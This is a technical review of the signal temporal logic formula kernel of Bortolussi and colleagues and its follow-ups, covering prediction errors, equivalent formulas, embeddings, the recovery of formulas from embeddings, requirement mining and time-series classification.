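Bortolussi and colleagues conclude that the same kernel works for different systems, "not requiring any access to the model". This is true of the kernel itself, but in the experiments on the biochemical models, they used statistics from the models' runs to rescale the trajectories before evaluating any formula. They subtracted each variable's sample mean and divided by its sample standard deviation, so that the values had about the same range as under μ₀.

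Rescaling matters because the kernel distinguishes formulas only by their robustness on trajectories from μ₀, which mostly stay between −3 and 3. Suppose the number of molecules x in a cell has mean 500 and standard deviation 50. Then x ≥ 450 is usually true and x ≥ 550 is usually false. Under μ₀, both formulas are practically always false with a normalized robustness of −1, so the kernel treats them as identical. In terms of the rescaled variable z, they become z ≥ −1 and z ≥ 1, which the kernel can distinguish.

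A user who has only a list of formulas and their probabilities cannot do this conversion. In the paper's example of a buyer and a manufacturer, the manufacturer could publish the mean and standard deviation of each variable, so the buyer would need no runs but would depend on these two extra figures per variable. An expert might also guess them, although the paper includes no test of how much a wrong guess would affect the predictions.

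Rescaling also made the test formulas easier to handle than some real requirements. The random thresholds had mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so most lay within the range where the rescaled system spends most of its time. A safety limit is often far outside that range, where few training formulas have thresholds.

For the biochemical models, the paper reports results for robustness and for accuracy on single trajectories, but not for satisfaction probability, which its opening question is about. It tests satisfaction probability only on trajectories from μ₀, the distribution used to define the kernel, so the kernel fits the system exactly and no rescaling is needed. Saveri and colleagues later tested predictions of satisfaction probability on other systems.

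## Limits of the kernel and later work on them

Bortolussi co-wrote the main follow-ups to the 2022 paper, with Nenzi on several of them and Křetínský on one. The follow-ups therefore extend the inventors' own work on the kernel and don't check it independently.

### Satisfaction probabilities on other systems

Saveri and colleagues predicted satisfaction probabilities on systems other than μ₀, but still computed the kernel with μ₀ and trained on 1000 random formulas. With the original kernel, the median relative errors were 2.4% for Immigration, 4.3% for Isomerization and 6.4% for Transcription. The 2022 paper had reported 0.8% under μ₀ for three variables.

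They also added SIRS, an epidemic model in which 100 people move from susceptible to infected to recovered and then become susceptible again. The errors on SIRS were:

| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative error | 0.2% | 2.8% | 85% | 383% |
| Absolute error | 0.008 | 0.026 | 0.088 | 0.60 |

The typical error is small, but a quarter of the formulas had relative errors above 85%. Low probabilities probably explain most of these. In another SIRS experiment in the same paper, about a quarter of the random formulas had probabilities below 0.23. But low probabilities don't explain the largest absolute errors. One prediction in a hundred was off by more than 0.60, which is worse than the maximum error of 0.5 from always predicting 1/2. Under μ₀, the 99th percentile of the absolute error was only 0.072.

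### Formulas with the same meaning

Two formulas are equivalent if exactly the same trajectories satisfy them. Bortolussi and colleagues acknowledge that equivalent formulas can differ in robustness and leave a better definition to future work.

Equivalent formulas can have different robustness. For example, "x ≥ 0 and x < 0" has robustness min(x, −x) = −|x|, and "x ≥ 5 and x < 5" has robustness −|x − 5|. No trajectory satisfies either formula, so they are equivalent, but on a trajectory that starts at 0.1, their robustness values are −0.1 and −4.9.

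Under μ₀, the average of |x| · |x − 5| at time 0 is about 3.99, and the two feature vectors have lengths 1 and √26, or about 5.10. This gives k₀ = 0.78, and with σ² = 0.2 the final similarity is about 0.34 instead of 1. Normalized robustness raises it only to about 0.56. Knowing that one contradiction has probability 0 therefore gives a regression too little information about the other. For expected robustness, the kernel is right to distinguish the two contradictions, because their averages differ (−0.8 and −5).

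The opposite mistake occurs when formulas differ only on trajectories that are rare under μ₀. At time 0, x ≥ 4 holds on about one trajectory in 32,000 and x ≥ 5 on about one in 3.5 million, so their probabilities differ by a factor of about 110. But their robustness values, x − 4 and x − 5, are nearly proportional on typical trajectories, so the kernel gives them a similarity of 0.99.

Ordinary rewriting of a formula into an equivalent one has little effect on the kernel. In 2026, Candussio and colleagues generated about 3000 pairs of equivalent formulas with rules such as replacing A ∧ B by ¬(¬A ∨ ¬B), and the average kernel similarity within a pair was 0.997. For random formulas with up to ten variables, Saveri and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.95) between the distance separating two formulas' kernel embeddings and how often the formulas agree on whether a trajectory satisfies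 them.

A kernel based only on satisfaction would make equivalent formulas identical. Saveri and Bortolussi built one for propositional logic, which has no time or real-valued variables, in *Towards Invertible Semantic-Preserving Embeddings of Logical Formulae* (2023). In their kernel, a value of 0.8 means that two formulas agree on 90% of truth assignments and disagree on 10%. Replacing robustness with its sign would also make equivalent STL formulas identical, but it would discard the margins needed to predict robustness. It would not help with rare trajectories either, since x ≥ 4 and x ≥ 5 are both false on nearly all trajectories.

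Two formulas can have similar robustness but very different probabilities, even without contradictions or rare trajectories. If a system always stays at x = 0, then x ≥ −0.01 has probability 1 and x ≥ 0.01 has probability 0, although their robustness differs by only 0.02. *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* (Renganathan, 2026) studies this sensitivity in general and relates it to the probability that robustness is close to zero. It also defines a distance between formulas, intended to prove what happens when thresholds and time windows change slightly, not to predict one formula's probability from others.

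### Shorter embeddings that people can partly interpret

With 1000 training formulas, the kernel represents every formula by a list of 1000 similarities. The list is long and redundant, and a single entry is hard to interpret. The method of Saveri and colleagues, stl2vec, shortens it using kernel principal component analysis:

1. Compute the similarities between all pairs of training formulas, and centre the resulting matrix so that the average feature vector becomes zero.
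2. Find the eigenvectors of this matrix. They correspond to directions in feature space, and each eigenvalue measures how much the formulas vary along its direction.
3. Keep the d directions with the largest eigenvalues. The embedding of any formula is its d coordinates along them, which follow from its similarities to the training formulas.

For three variables, 10 directions cover 95% of the variance and 13 cover 98%. For ten variables, the same levels require 24 and 35 directions. The directions depend little on the choice of training formulas. Saveri et al. compared 50 training sets of varying complexity, and the leading directions from any two sets had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95.

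If the formulas have n variables, the authors can interpret the first 1 + 2n coordinates:

- The first coordinate follows the median robustness of the formula on trajectories from μ₀.
- The next n coordinates, one for each variable, reflect similarity to formulas about that variable whose robustness varies widely. Most of these formulas are strongly satisfied on about as many trajectories as they are strongly violated on.
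- The last n coordinates reflect how much the robustness changes when one variable is set to zero throughout.

For example, the contradiction "x never drops below 0, and x drops below 0 at some point" has a first coordinate of −0.064, close to the bottom of the usual range of ±0.07. A formula that is always true has a first coordinate of 0.059. Both have a second coordinate close to zero because their robustness varies little.

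These interpretations are correlations rather than exact translations. Under μ₀, the median correlations were above 0.97 for the first coordinate, 0.84 for the next group and 0.8 for the last. With SIRS in place of μ₀, the median for the first coordinate stayed at 0.98, but those for the other two groups fell as low as 0.53 and 0.57.

Accurate prediction takes many more coordinates than one would expect from the variance figures. With 500 coordinates, the errors were practically the same as with the full kernel. With 250, the median relative error for satisfaction probability on Transcription rose from 6.4% to 8.5%, and the increases on the other systems were smaller. With only the 1 + 2n interpretable coordinates, the median relative error was about 25%, so a predictor whose every input has a rough meaning is much less accurate.

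Short embeddings were better than the full list for another task. Saveri et al. trained a neural network to take the embedding of a formula and generate SIRS trajectories that satisfy the formula. The median satisfaction probability of the test formulas rose from 0.52 on ordinary SIRS runs to 0.95 on trajectories generated with 250 coordinates, but only to 0.73 with the full list of 1000 similarities. Saveri et al. suspect that the redundant information in the full list makes learning harder. The network still failed on many formulas with 250 coordinates, where the lower quartile was 0.19, slightly below the 0.23 for ordinary runs.

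### From an embedding back to a formula

The kernel offers no direct way to turn an embedding back into a formula. This is a problem for anyone who searches the space of embeddings for the best formula for some purpose and then wants to read the result. Different formulas with the same robustness have the same embedding, and many points in that space do not correspond to any formula.

Saveri and Bortolussi (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Mining of Temporal Logic Specifications from Data*, look up the nearest formula in a database. To build the database, they listed all formula structures with at most three variables and five operators and comparisons, filled in thresholds from −4 to 4 and times from 0 to 100, and removed near-duplicates, which left about 10 million formulas. This took about 20 hours, but a search for 1000 formulas takes about a second.

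In tests with random formulas, the median kernel similarity between a formula and its nearest match in the database was 0.90 for formulas with up to five operators and comparisons, and 0.85 for those with 16 to 20. The database therefore has usable approximations even for formulas much longer than any it contains.

In *Bridging Logic and Learning*, Candussio, Saveri and colleagues (2025) instead used 78,000 formulas to train a Transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, to write a formula symbol by symbol from its embedding. They checked results by evaluating the original and recovered formulas on the same trajectories. The table compares the best version of the Transformer with the database on 3,000 test formulas.

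| | Database | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Median cosine similarity of the robustness values | 0.926 | 0.985 |
| Trajectories that satisfy only one of the two formulas, median | 9.1% | 2.7% |
| The same share, 99th percentile | 48% | 66% |

The Transformer was clearly better than the database on typical formulas, but its worst errors were larger. For one formula in a hundred, it returned one that disagreed with the original on about two thirds or more of the trajectories. The database also did better on a set of more deeply nested formulas, while the best Transformer did better on a set of 15 requirements from engineering benchmarks.

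Both studies applied their method to requirement mining, which means finding a formula that describes observed behaviour. The input is a set of regular trajectories and a set of anomalous ones. The method looks for a formula φ with a high value of

G(φ) = (m₁ − m₂)/(s₁ + s₂),

where m₁ and s₁ are the mean and standard deviation of its robustness on the regular trajectories, and m₂ and s₂ those on the anomalous ones. A high value means that φ separates the two sets clearly. An optimization algorithm proposes a promising embedding, the database or the Transformer turns it into a formula, and the value of G for that formula guides the next proposal.

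Using the database, Saveri and Bortolussi found formulas that misclassified between 0% and 7% of the test trajectories on five datasets, including train speeds, ship movements and robot failures. Each search took less than 15 seconds, compared with 22 to 73 seconds in earlier work by others, though part of the speedup comes from running every step on a graphics card. The formulas were short. For example, one that distinguishes still people from moving ones only requires a measure of acceleration to stay above a threshold.

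The paper states that these formulas never produce false positives, but its figures show some false positives and no false negatives. Recall was 1, so the formulas accepted every regular trajectory. Precision was between 0.93 and 1, so some of the trajectories they accepted were anomalous. For a safety monitor, missing an anomaly is usually a more serious error than rejecting a regular trajectory.

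The Transformer brought no improvement on this task. On four of the same datasets, its best version was at least 90% accurate, compared with 97% to 100% for the database, although the two studies split the data differently. A search took about 300 seconds with the larger Transformer and 120 with the smaller one. Candussio and colleagues explain that the optimization often proposes embeddings that belong to no formula. The Transformer then outputs an invalid formula, whereas a database lookup always returns a valid one.

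### A neural network that imitates the kernel

Embedding a new formula with the kernel requires computing the formula's robustness on thousands of trajectories. The embedding also depends on the reference formulas the user chose, so two embeddings are comparable only if they use the same ones. To avoid both problems, Candussio and colleagues (2026) trained a Transformer that converts the text of a formula into an embedding of 1024 numbers. Training on 3.3 million formulas adjusted the model so that the inner product of two embeddings matched the kernel similarity of their formulas, with extra weight on the pairs with the largest errors.

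The table shows the cost of embedding 2000 formulas on the same hardware. Each trajectory had 1000 points.

| Method | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel, 500 trajectories | 2.2 s | 4.9 GB |
| Kernel, 1000 trajectories | 3.0 s | 8.7 GB |
| Kernel, 16,000 trajectories | 49 s | 123 GB |
| Transformer | 2.2 s | 1.5 GB |

The Transformer is much faster than the kernel with 16,000 trajectories but no faster than the kernel with 500. The 2022 experiments used 10,000 trajectories of only 100 points, which gives as many values per formula as 1000 trajectories of 1000 points. If computing time depends on the number of values, as the paper's formula for it implies, the Transformer would have saved less than a second per 2000 formulas in the 2022 setting. It would still have used much less memory.

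The savings come with lower accuracy. Candussio et al. trained the same small neural network to predict values under μ₀, once from the Transformer's embeddings and once from the kernel similarities. The mean absolute error for satisfaction probability was 0.062 with the Transformer and 0.023 with the kernel. For average robustness, it was 0.399 with the Transformer and 0.064 with the kernel. An error of 0.062 in probability may be acceptable for sorting or searching large collections of formulas, but it is too large for most statements about a system's reliability.

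The Transformer's similarity scores also reflect meaning slightly less well. Pairs of equivalent formulas had an average similarity of 0.966, against 0.997 with the kernel. Pairs with similar text but different meanings averaged 0.308 with the Transformer and 0.225 with the kernel. The Transformer is also less flexible, because replacing μ₀ means training it again, whereas the kernel only has to be recomputed.

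### What became of the proposed uses

Of the proposals made in 2022, requirement mining has advanced furthest. Bortolussi and colleagues suggested searching a continuous space of formulas instead of trying out formula structures, and the database and the Transformer later made that possible.

Another proposal was to correct specifications. An engineer's formula may not express what the engineer meant, and the closest simple formula might match it better. The 2025 Transformer does part of this. Candussio and colleagues found that it tends to return formulas that are shorter than the originals but close in meaning, though they did not test whether the shorter formulas are closer to what someone intended. A formula close in meaning to a wrong one will often be wrong in the same way, so the idea is more promising for small slips, such as an unnecessary condition that makes a formula complicated.

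The 2022 paper also proposed choosing training formulas that differ clearly from those already selected, so that fewer would be enough. Saveri and Bortolussi used this kind of selection to remove near-duplicates from their database, but they drew the 1000 reference formulas for the embeddings at random and did not test whether a more varied training set would improve predictions of satisfaction probability. A smaller training set would save work for a manufacturer who has to measure and publish a probability for every formula in it.

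In game-based synthesis, an algorithm constructs a controller by treating its task as a game against the environment. Bortolussi et al. hoped the kernel would help the algorithm learn from solved games which moves to try first. Two years later, Saveri and colleagues still listed synthesizing robot controllers as future work.

Time-series classification was not among the uses sketched in 2022. It assigns recorded signals, such as sensor readings, to classes. Ferfoglia, Silvetti and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Concept Learning over Time Series via Temporal Logic Semantics*, proposed a classifier that explains its decisions with STL formulas. They extended the kernel so that it can compare a trajectory τ with a formula φ:

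k(τ, φ) = ∫ ρ_τ(ξ) ρ(φ, ξ) dμ₀(ξ), with ρ_τ(ξ) = 2 exp(−‖ξ − τ‖²/ε) − 1.

The function ρ_τ serves as the robustness for the trajectory τ. It is 1 when ξ equals τ and approaches −1 as ξ moves away from τ, at a rate set by ε. A formula therefore gets a high value if it holds on trajectories near τ and fails on distant ones.

The classifier uses a fixed set of short, varied formulas. It measures how well a signal matches each formula and how unusual that match would be for the other classes. A final layer then combines the results to choose a class. The explanation for one signal joins the most influential formulas with "and". For a whole class, the method joins formulas from many such explanations with "or".

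That paper, from August 2025, contained only a plan for the evaluation. *Guided by Stars* (Ferfoglia, Silvetti and colleagues, 2025), the full version published in November, reports competitive accuracy on a range of real datasets. Its formula for ρ_τ is the squared distance divided by ε, which would give the highest values to the trajectories least like τ. The text describes ρ_τ as a measure of similarity, so the formula is probably missing the exponential from the August version.
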